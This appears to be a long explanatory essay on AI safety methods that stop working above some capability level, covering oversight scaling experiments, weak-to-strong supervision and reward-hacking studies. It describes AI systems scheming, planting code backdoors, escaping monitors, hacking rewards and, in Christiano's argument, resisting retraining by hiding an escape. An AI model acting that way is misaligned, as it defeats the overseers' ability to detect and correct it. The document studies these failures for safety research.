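# Judging AI safety methods that work only up to some capability ceiling

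## What it means for a safety method to have a capability ceiling

AI safety methods are meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. They include training a system to behave well, testing it before release, monitoring it in use and restricting what it can access. Researchers expect many of these methods to work only up to some level of AI capability. A method's capability ceiling is the level above which it no longer prevents the harm its designers meant it to prevent.

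A parent who checks a child's homework is using a method with a ceiling, which is the parent's own knowledge of mathematics. While the homework is long multiplication, the parent can redo every sum and catches nearly all wrong answers, whether the child was careless, confused or copying from a friend. Some years later the homework is calculus, which the parent never learned. The parent still checks it every evening and can see that the page is full and the handwriting tidy, but no longer catches wrong answers.

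In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes much of the difficulty with advanced AI in similar terms. People can often judge an AI system's work by inspecting the output, but as the work gets harder to inspect, they need some other basis for trusting it.

### The basic terms

Capability means what an AI system can do, such as write software, plan over long periods, persuade people or carry out research. Broadly superhuman AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. A limited method is a safety method with an expected ceiling below that level. A method meant to scale is designed to keep working however capable the AI becomes.

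Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper's example is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. Ideally, when an alignment process appeared to have worked, the developer could be confident that it had. Researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, wrote in 2025 that the field is unlikely to reach that point in time.

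Control means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is not aligned. Shah and colleagues borrow the idea from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy. It gets only the access it needs, and someone monitors how it uses that access. Engineers use the word more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the engineering sense of "control" as regulating a running system's behaviour to get a desired outcome, which would include alignment.

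Takeover means AI systems gaining power that humans cannot take back. It doesn't require a single dominant system. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith describes many AI systems with different aims that each escape human control, fight and trade with one another, and together end up with all the power. He does not count it as takeover when people voluntarily hand power to AI systems, though he points out that this makes a later takeover easier. Policy writing more often uses the phrase "loss of control", which can cover more. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

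Scheming is an AI system hiding its aims in order to gain power later. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), his post about returning to lead the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano explains why this worries researchers. An AI that wanted only to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of alignment, because a scheming system would produce them too.

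### A frontier and a range

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) offers a simple model that places AI capability on a single scale. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. As the frontier advances, the developer's task is to keep it within the safety range. Takeover becomes a real danger when the frontier moves beyond that range.

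Carlsmith describes three "security factors" that keep the range ahead of the frontier. Safety progress extends the range, for example through better ways of shaping an AI system's motivations or closing off its options for doing harm. Risk evaluation tracks the frontier and the edge of the range and forecasts where the next system will land, using tests for dangerous capabilities and structured arguments that a system is safe. Capability restraint slows or redirects development so that the frontier does not cross the edge. A cautious company can exercise some restraint alone, but restraint can also come from agreements between companies, limits on computing power or government enforcement.

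He compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave where parts of the rock are covered in toxic slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for finding it. The lamp represents safety progress, and the flashlight represents risk evaluation. The explorers' ability to stand still until they have cleared the way represents restraint.

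In this model, a limited method extends the safety range only up to some point. It is useful while the frontier stays below that point. When the frontier gets there, the developer needs either another method that works at higher capabilities or the restraint to stop, and either way someone has to know roughly where the point is. The point also depends on how much risk people will accept. Carlsmith notes that safety is a matter of degree, and that the model works with any fixed standard, such as a given probability of failure. Two people with different standards will therefore place the same method's ceiling at different capability levels.

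The model's most obvious simplification is that it puts capability on a single scale, when real systems are better at some tasks than others. Shah and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and understands proteins far better than any human, but can't run a company. A monitoring method could likewise fail on computer code at a much lower capability level than on essays. Carlsmith concedes that capability has many dimensions and says the model extends to them. In the extended model, the safety range becomes a region in a space of capabilities, and developers have to stay out of the unsafe parts of that space.

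The alignment researcher John Wentworth addressed this in a comment on Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *AI for AI safety*. He called the single dimension an obvious oversimplification, but a reasonable one as long as readers remember that the model is a toy. He had more trouble with the safety range, which could mean three very different levels: the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best current understanding, what it could deploy safely given realistic assumptions about how well its staff coordinate, or what it would in fact manage without disaster. He thought no company of more than about ten people had ever met the first standard in a new field. He also asked whose range and whose frontier the model describes, since humanity's survival depends on those of every developer, and doubted that it makes sense to treat the two separately when most actions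 move both.

Carlsmith replied that he had already named many of these complications, including that there are multiple developers and that a developer able to deploy safely might not do so. He had tried richer versions and preferred the simple one. He agreed that the two lines are not independent, but still found it natural to think that risk rises with the frontier and that safety has to keep up.

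That is a fair defence of a teaching diagram, but anyone judging a particular method still has to answer Wentworth's question about the range. A method's ceiling can be much higher when the most careful possible users apply it than when an ordinary company applies it under a deadline.

### When a method breaks down

When pressed to guess, Christiano gives a 20-30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This is the best-known recent estimate of where existing methods stop working.

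Christiano sorts most current research into three kinds: studying how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. He worries that the approaches within each kind could fail together. If very capable models come to game their training however developers set it up, every approach that relies on adjusting the set-up fails at once. Monitoring methods also share a weakness. Even people optimistic about them typically expect trouble once humans can no longer recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out, and Christiano adds that nobody knows when that would happen. Detection helps only if there is a good response to what it finds. The 20-30% is an experienced researcher's personal judgement and wasn't calculated.

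Only the discussion under the post made clear what counts as breaking down. One commenter found the estimate hard to reconcile with Christiano's own statement that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. The commenter argued that if current methods already fail to align current systems, it makes no sense to speak of a 70-80% chance that they will scale to superhuman ones.

Christiano answered that he meant something narrower, that a method breaks down when developers can no longer use it to "get competitive work out of an AI system without having it take over". By that standard, existing methods have not broken down. Existing systems will not take over, he said, because a few lines of defence remain before they pose a significant risk of doing so, though he was unsure how long those would last. He also thought that developers are nowhere near the limits of their current methods.

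Because the definition requires a method to be competitive, Christiano would not count sealing an AI in a box and never using it as a working method, even though a company could make almost any AI safe that way. The requirement also makes the ceiling depend on the state of the industry. Carlsmith similarly writes that a safety technique has to be competitive enough that nobody else causes a takeover by building something less safe, and that how competitive this is depends on the actual rivals. A technique that slows a system by half might be adequate if there is only one careful developer, but useless if five are racing.

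Because Christiano defines breakdown by reference to takeover, a method can let through a good deal of deception, cheating on tests or unauthorised activity without having broken down in his sense. He and the commenter were asking about different harms, which explains much of their disagreement. A capability ceiling is always specific to both a method and a harm. For example, a training method that developers introduced to stop a model from cheating at its tasks may have passed its ceiling already, while the same developers' whole set of defences against takeover still holds.

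The commenter had a second complaint, which this answer does not resolve. The commenter said that most of what companies call alignment is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour. As far as the commenter could tell, a recent wave of cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates across all models, even though some developers invested far more in alignment than others. The commenter added that supervision was so poor that developers took weeks to notice their models hacking outside companies. Christiano replied that his "existing techniques" include adjusting the training tasks and running a simple AI monitor over live traffic, and that he thinks such changes are more likely to help than the commenter does. Neither offered evidence that would settle the disagreement. But if the commenter is right about the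 incidents, they are evidence against the assumption that investing more in current methods makes models much safer, and Christiano's 70-80% depends on that assumption.

Christiano thinks there is a very good chance that existing methods do not fundamentally break down but developers still fail to implement them well enough. A reader asked how this could fit with his estimates, since he puts both the chance of a fundamental breakdown and the overall chance of takeover at about 20-30%. He replied that the two figures are similar partly by coincidence. A breakdown might not lead to takeover, because people might find new methods in time or agree not to build AI they cannot control.

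As an invented example, suppose the probabilities of breakdown and of takeover are both 25%, and that half of all breakdowns end in takeover. Breakdowns then account for 12.5 percentage points of the takeover risk. The other 12.5 points must come from the 75% of cases in which the methods could have worked, so about one in six of those cases would also end in takeover. On these numbers, a higher ceiling would address only half the risk, because the other half would come from developers failing to use methods that could have worked.

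### What level a method is for

Developers build safety methods for AI systems with very different capabilities, and it is unfair to judge a method at a capability level it wasn't designed for.

The lowest target is today's systems. For example, a developer might notice that its current model cheats on programming tasks, change the training, and measure whether the cheating falls. If it does, the work has succeeded, whether or not the same fix would work on a much stronger model. Two of the six parts of a safety goal in Carlsmith's notes are the properties a developer wants from its system and the confidence it wants that the same techniques would work on more capable ones. A developer can fully achieve those properties without having any of that confidence.

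Other methods, including Google DeepMind's plan, are for systems of roughly human level, meaning systems about as good as skilled people at most intellectual work. Shah and colleagues designed the plan for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They see no fundamental obstacle to AI going further, but they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work and say their approach need not withstand arbitrarily capable systems. They justify this limit by assuming that capabilities grow without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort put into them, so developers can test the approach as systems improve and plan a few steps ahead. Progress could still be fast in calendar time. But if the assumption is wrong, a single new model could pass the plan's ceiling before anyone had tested the plan near it.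 Carlsmith is also interested in roughly human-level systems because he hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI could greatly help safety work but could not yet take over.

The most ambitious target is safety at every level of capability. Carlsmith calls this "safety at all scales" and defines it as being able to safely build even the most powerful AI agents that science and technology will ever allow. A stricter version requires the same techniques to work at all of those levels. He rejects both as goals for people now. He argues that humans should not try to think through every problem of maximal superintelligence in advance when they could first get safe help from an AI only just past the threshold of superintelligence. If that AI tried its hardest and could not find a safe way to go further, humans would not have found one either.

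His argument leaves room for limited methods, since developers could use a series of them to reach higher capability levels, but only if each one works until the next is ready. Christiano's estimate concerns a capability level between DeepMind's target and Carlsmith's maximum. He thinks a gap between methods at that level is likely enough that he has returned to ARC to work on a more ambitious backup.

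### What decides a limited method's value

Much depends on the capability level at which the method fails, and for the gravest harms there is little evidence about that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it difficult to assess the thresholds at which AI models would be likely enough to undermine control that mandatory safeguards would be justified. It also finds too little evidence to say reliably whether and how today's capabilities and tendencies would scale into a loss of control.

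A ceiling in an unknown place is less dangerous if people notice when a system passes it, so the second question is whether they would notice. The parent with the calculus homework at least knows that the subject has changed. The third question is what people gain while the method still works, which might be time to prepare or useful research by AI systems they can still manage. The last is whether developers use that time to prepare for the method's failure, or treat its success so far as a reason to build the next system sooner.

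## How supervision weakens as the gap between overseer and AI grows

Many limited methods rely on an overseer, a person or AI system that checks another system's work. The capability gap is how much more capable the overseen system is than its overseer. "Scalable oversight" methods are meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. In one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge.

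In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often such oversight would succeed at a given gap between overseer and AI. They noted that US regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as a less than one in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor core. Most guarantees for oversight, by contrast, had been qualitative.

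### Oversight as a game

Their model treats oversight as a game between two AI systems, an overseer and an opponent that tries to get something past it. Every game has a winner, so researchers can rate the systems the way chess federations rate players, by having many pairs play many games.

The ratings follow the Elo system, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

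p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated equal to its opponent wins half of their games. If the opponent is rated 200 points higher, the overseer wins 24% of games, falling to 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten.

A model can be good at hiding things but poor at spotting them, so each model gets a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues then studied how these ratings depend on general capability. They measured capability roughly, using each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

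They expected skill at any game to be flat at both ends of the capability scale and to rise in a straight line in between. Below some level, extra capability makes no difference, since a slightly brighter toddler still loses every game of chess. Above some higher level it makes no difference either, because two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. They tested this on a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy, in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. The models' ratings were flat at first, then rose, then levelled off once the models had found the strategy. Some weaker models strayed from the curve, perhaps because Arena votes partly measure what people like rather than capability.

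The slope of the middle part matters in practice, for example if a developer always uses an overseer 100 points less capable than the system it checks. If skill at overseeing rises faster with capability than skill at evading, this arrangement gets safer as both models improve. If skill at evading rises faster, oversight gets worse even though the gap stays the same.

### Results from four games

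Engels and colleagues ran four games that resemble oversight more closely. In one, Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. More capable models played both roles better, but the villagers, who act as overseers, improved faster.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third model, the judge, picks a side. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Two other question sets gave similar results. On a fourth, neither the judge's capability nor the debaters' made much difference.

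The result was the opposite in Backdoor Code, where one model plants a hidden flaw in a working program and the overseer inspects it. The attackers' ratings rose more steeply than the overseers'.

The last game, Wargames, is a role-play about a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI trying to escape, another plays the monitor trying to stop it, and a narrator model decides what happens. More capable models were better monitors but barely better at escaping. In both Debate and Wargames, the overseer's capability affected the outcome much more than its opponent's, at least among the models tested.

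Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points more capable than the overseer. The success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These figures allow for intermediate overseers wherever those would help. Debate's rate is by far the highest, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other three games.

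The fourteen models in the experiment had Arena scores between 1103 and 1377, a span of 274 points, so all four figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. This is a particular problem for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest attackers hardly did better than 50% against the weakest overseers in the games played. The 10.0% comes from extending a steep line for attackers and a shallow one for overseers beyond the data.

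There is also some reason to doubt that the steep line continues. Stronger models produced more flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past the overseer. Once nearly all of an attacker's flaws work, it can't improve further in that way, and its rating should level off. The calculation assumes the rating never levels off, so it may be too pessimistic for this game.

There is little doubt that the gap between overseer and AI matters in some form. The evaluation organisation METR found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the relative strength of an agent and its monitor affected how accurately the monitor detected unauthorised tasks.

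### Chains of overseers

If a gap is too wide for one overseer, developers could try to cross it in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. As a strategy for developing AI safely, this is a form of bootstrapping. Each stage is easier than crossing the whole gap at once, but every stage has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage.

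An invented example shows when this helps. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general capability adds exactly one rating point in either role. The rules of the even game favour neither side, while those of the favourable game give the overseer 400 extra rating points, perhaps because it can inspect everything its opponent does.

| Steps | Gap per step | Even game: each step | Even game: whole chain | Favourable game: each step | Favourable game: whole chain |
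|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 24% | 6% | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 32% | 3% | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 36% | 2% | 85% | 52% |

In the even game, splitting oversight into a chain of steps only lowers the chance of success. The overseer is always the weaker player, so no step can succeed more than half the time. Adding a step narrows the gap at each one, but this doesn't raise their success rates enough to make up for the extra step that has to succeed. In the favourable game, two steps are better than one, but a third adds more risk than it removes.

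Engels and colleagues proved general versions of both results for games in which the two roles improve at the same rate. If the rules favour neither side, a single step is best. As the overseer's advantage grows without limit, the best number of steps approaches roughly one for every 174 points of the gap (exactly, the gap × ln 10 / 400). That is 2.3 steps for a 400-point gap and 8.6 for a 1,500-point gap.

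With the same method, the best chain gets longer as the gap widens in three of the four games: Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, a single step is best for small gaps and two steps are best for a middle range. For larger gaps a single step is best again, because attackers gain more from capability than overseers do.

The choice of game matters more than the length of the chain. In the invented example, adding a second step raises success from 50% to 58%, while giving the overseer another 400 points of advantage raises it to 91% with one step and 94% with two. Developers who want to oversee stronger systems should therefore look for arrangements that favour the overseer, such as better access to the other system's work, before considering how many intermediate models to use.

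The example also shows how much a method's ceiling depends on how reliable it has to be. With the 400-point advantage and a single step, the overseer wins half the time at a gap of 400 points. To win 90% of the time, it needs a gap of no more than about 18 points. To fail only once in 10,000 times, it would have to be 1,600 points ahead after counting its advantage, but in this game it is only 400 points ahead when the two systems are equally capable.

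Oversight also has to work repeatedly. Engels and colleagues point out that if one failure is enough to lose control permanently, the chance of still having control falls exponentially with the number of attempts. At 99% success per attempt, that chance drops to one half after about 69 attempts.

This multiplication assumes the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and acknowledge that in real chains one step could affect the next, which might make errors accumulate or shrink.

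### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

The games test whether an overseer can catch an opponent, while an older line of experiments tests whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model to do a task well. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large study of this kind at OpenAI, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models in place of human supervisors and larger ones in place of superhuman AI.

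They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, making some mistakes. They then trained a large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is:

(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

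If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% when trained on correct labels but 70% when trained on the small model's labels, the weak supervision has recovered half the gap. Recovering none of it would mean the large model did no better than its supervisor.

The large models nearly always did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so even flawed labels can show it which task to do. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. Adding a training term that rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%.

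Results were much poorer for reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Training on weak labels usually recovered about 10% of the gap. Reward modelling was the task closest to how companies align their chatbots, so this result bears most directly on safety.

A wider gap did not always make supervision less effective. As the large model grew, weak supervision recovered a larger share of the gap on language tasks but a smaller share on chess puzzles. In reward modelling with a wide gap, the large model often improved early in training, then got worse as it began to learn its supervisor's mistakes.

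Later studies mostly found that supervision works less well across wider gaps, though their tasks and methods differed. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in image recognition, the share of the performance gap recovered fell steadily as the gap between the models widened. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains in alignment when the two models were closer in size. Changes in the data can weaken supervision as much as a wide gap can. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the strong model did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

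*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on gaps. Strong models wrote solutions to mathematics problems while a weaker expert model, the teacher, scored each word or word fragment. Every strong model did better than its weak teacher. One with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) reached 77.7% with a half-billion-parameter teacher that itself scored 39.8%. It reached 87.3% with a teacher of its own size.

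In another version, the researchers first had the strong model imitate the weak teacher's written solutions. This lowered its score by 32 points, to about the teacher's level, and later training did not repair the damage. The imitation stage lowered the final score by 6.6 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 15.7 points for one with 7 billion and 19.4 points for the one with 14 billion. A weak supervisor evidently does more harm by giving a strong model solutions to imitate than by scoring the strong model's own attempts, and the harm grows as the gap between them widens.

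These experiments also tested supervision through chains of intermediate models. Burns and colleagues found that chains clearly helped on chess puzzles, helped only a little on language tasks, and didn't help in reward modelling. Bao and colleagues found that every chain did slightly worse than training directly from the smallest expert, by about one to three percentage points at 7 billion parameters and one point at 14 billion. An intermediate teacher that scored 53.0% produced a worse student than the original expert, which scored 39.8%. Bao and colleagues suggest that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it has something new to teach.

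Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got the opposite result on chess puzzles by discarding unreliable labels. They trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activity which of that model's answers were right, and kept only the answers the network scored highest. A chain of models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters then reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% for a single step. Without the filter, the chain reached 39.1% and the single step 38.1%.

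The filter has to learn from examples with known correct answers. It worked on new questions of a similar kind, but became less reliable when the type of task changed. Above a real capability ceiling, people would lack correct answers for the hardest tasks and would have to hope that a filter trained on easier ones still worked.

### Human overseers and real systems

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might overstate how well people could supervise superhuman AI. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, because they learn from human text, so a model trained on human judgements could learn to reproduce them, errors included. The large models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small ones. Second, those large models had probably seen human-level answers to similar tasks in their training data, which would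 have made the right behaviour easier to bring out. Training data may contain no such examples of superhuman abilities.

Performance gap recovered is also limited as a way to find a ceiling, because calculating it requires correct answers. Researchers can measure the trend on questions whose answers they already know, but not at the point where humans can no longer judge the answers. The Elo results have a similar problem, because a gap of 400 points describes how often people prefer one chatbot to another, and nobody knows how many points separate a human expert from a broadly superhuman system. The models in those games were also told to act as opponents, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how a system with its own reasons to deceive would act.

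Methods that work on small models can fail on commercial ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents at Anthropic raised the share of the gap recovered on a chat task to 0.97, from the 0.23 that two researchers had reached with earlier methods, using models of half a billion and 4 billion parameters. When the team tried another of the agents' leading methods on a production model, the score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect a poor setup rather than a fundamental limit. There is little further evidence from real use, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

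Experiments with human overseers are less encouraging than those with small models. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The participants could question the model before deciding, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

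Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They concluded that part of the success probably came from people knowing things the model did not. A person could answer a question themselves when they knew the answer and defer to the model on the rest, without judging its reasoning. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, so good results from human oversight of an older model may not carry over to its successors.

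One way to cope with a gap is to accept less useful work from the stronger system. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), a strong agent proposes several actions, and weaker overseers score each one against a safe default such as doing nothing. The system penalizes an action more the further its scores are from the default's, and it adjusts the strength of this penalty as it runs. If the target failure rate is 5%, each observed failure raises the penalty 19 times as much as each success lowers it, so the penalty settles only when about one action in twenty fails. On software tasks, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned stronger agent close to the target failure rate.

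The guarantee does not depend on the size of the gap, but the agent's usefulness probably does. Overseers who understand less will have more trouble telling good actions from bad ones, so the agent will fall back on the default more often. Christiano's standard requires a working method to deliver competitive work, so by that standard this could count as a breakdown even if nothing harmful happened. The guarantee also requires a safe default and someone who observes each failure afterwards, in time to raise the penalty. These conditions are realistic for software bugs but not for a takeover, after which people could no longer raise the penalty.

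## How trained good behaviour can fail at higher capability

Even with competent overseers, an AI system can behave well throughout its training and then behave badly once it becomes more capable or meets a situation its training didn't cover. The best-studied reason is that training rewards something measurable that only approximates what the developers want.

### Optimising a stand-in

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. For example, a school that pays its teachers by exam results may get better teaching at first and a lot of exam drill later. In AI training, the measure is often a reward model's prediction of what people would prefer.

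In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising a language model against an imperfect reward model goes wrong. Tracking the true quality of answers would have taken too many human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers to score well on a small reward model, and recorded the large model's scores as the true ones.

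They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher scores. They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gain in true score was:

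best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the stand-in's errors reduce that benefit. In an invented example of best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. At d = 5 all the gain has gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than before any optimisation. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

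Random error in the stand-in can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. The top-scoring answers are then partly lucky, and each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises. For quality to fall, the stand-in must have a worse kind of error, such as badly overrating certain unusual answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about misaligned AI, calls this problem "Goodhart's Curse" in *Context disaster*. A search for the highest-scoring options also tends to find the options that the score overrates most.

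Reassuringly, Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the stand-in any more than one with 1.2 billion. Performance peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for both models. In this experiment, the ceiling depended on the quality of the stand-in and how hard the researchers optimised against it, and little on the size of the model they were training.

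Better stand-ins need more human feedback, and the returns diminish steeply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Doubling the safe amount of optimisation therefore means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, and even then the gain rises by only about 41%. Developers are unlikely to raise this kind of ceiling far just by collecting more feedback. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation in results. It also fitted well when Aouad and colleagues added random errors to their comparisons, whereas Gao and colleagues used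 error-free ones.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards across four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game). With five of the nine rewards, larger agents scored worse by the true measure, and in four of those five cases the drop was sudden.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed across all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road, so it never finished its journey, but the more numerous cars on the motorway could keep moving fast. Average speed had seemed a good reward until agents were capable enough to find this solution. Pan and colleagues warned that such shifts come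 with little notice, and that extrapolating from observed trends will not predict all of them.

### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking occurs when a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. Language models have many opportunities to do this because developers now train them on long programming and reasoning tasks scored by automatic tests.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using a test suite with three known loopholes. They measured whether the programs worked with a complete test suite that was not used in training. The share of programs passing the flawed tests climbed to 86%, while the share passing the complete tests rose to 49% at around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's answers were hacks. In its reasoning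 about a fixed set of hacked solutions, the model defended the solution as correct 82% of the time at step 40 and 14% of the time at step 200. At step 200, it acknowledged that the solution was wrong in 74% of cases.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same split when the reward comes from a written rubric. The split began at very different points in different training runs. Some affected models' scores on general ability tests barely fell, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

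A model that learns to hack its reward may also behave worse in other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI followed versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning. Deception about tool use and sabotage of oversight both increased in the version that learned to hack its reward, but decreased in the comparison model.

It is less clear that more capable models hack more. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning is associated with much higher hacking rates on identical tasks. But *SpecBench* (2026), which tests programming agents on long projects, finds that stronger models tend to hack less. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests because they had written code to fit the visible ones. Stronger models more often built what the specification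 required, though even the strongest did somewhat worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

Many models don't find loopholes in a reward by themselves. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on a flawed reward. Models first trained on examples that included some cheating were much more likely to learn to cheat, including models that had not done so without those examples.

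Most of these experiments involve loopholes that researchers planted and could measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, rates the evidence from reward hacking as consistent but weak. It treats models' ability to behave this way as established, but leaves open whether they would do so under natural conditions.

Researchers also disagree about whether training at today's scale creates a new problem. Noam Brown presented the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* on behalf of his fellow AI researcher Stephen McAleer. Brown explained that McAleer thinks heavy reinforcement learning produces more goal-directed agents that are harder to align, and that a little alignment training at the end won't fix them. Brown himself thinks it amplifies an old problem in more capable agents. If he is right, the curves from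 smaller experiments are a reasonable guide to training at larger scales, but if McAleer is right, they may miss whatever is new.

### Penalties that teach avoidance

Christiano worries that penalising bad behaviour in training will teach a system only to avoid the penalty. The system would still pursue reward, and would still cheat when it could do so without being caught. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made this failure look more likely.

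Christiano suggests that a system trying to cheat without being penalised might eventually escape human control, since that would be one way to avoid the penalty. The developer would try to detect the escape, regain control and retrain the system. To avoid being retrained, the system would have a reason to stop people from detecting the escape or regaining control. Christiano thinks very powerful, widely deployed systems could probably stop them permanently. He is unsure whether larger-scale training will produce systems that consistently seek reward, though he considers some of the alternatives worse.

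An invented example shows how capability can affect the incentive to cheat. A system that cares only about reward faces a hard task. Honest work succeeds half the time and earns one point for success and nothing for failure, so it averages half a point. Cheating earns one point if undetected and loses one point if detected. If the chance of detection is q, cheating averages 1 − 2q points, which beats honest work when q is below 25%. Raising the penalty to nine points lowers that threshold to 5%, but a more capable system might hide its cheating well enough to get below it.

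Greater capability can also reduce the incentive to cheat. If the system improves until honest work succeeds 90% of the time, then even with the one-point penalty, cheating has the higher expected score only when the chance of detection is below 5%. This may partly explain why stronger models hacked less in *SpecBench*, where every model had the same tasks. Outside a benchmark, developers give stronger models harder tasks, which restores the incentive to cheat.

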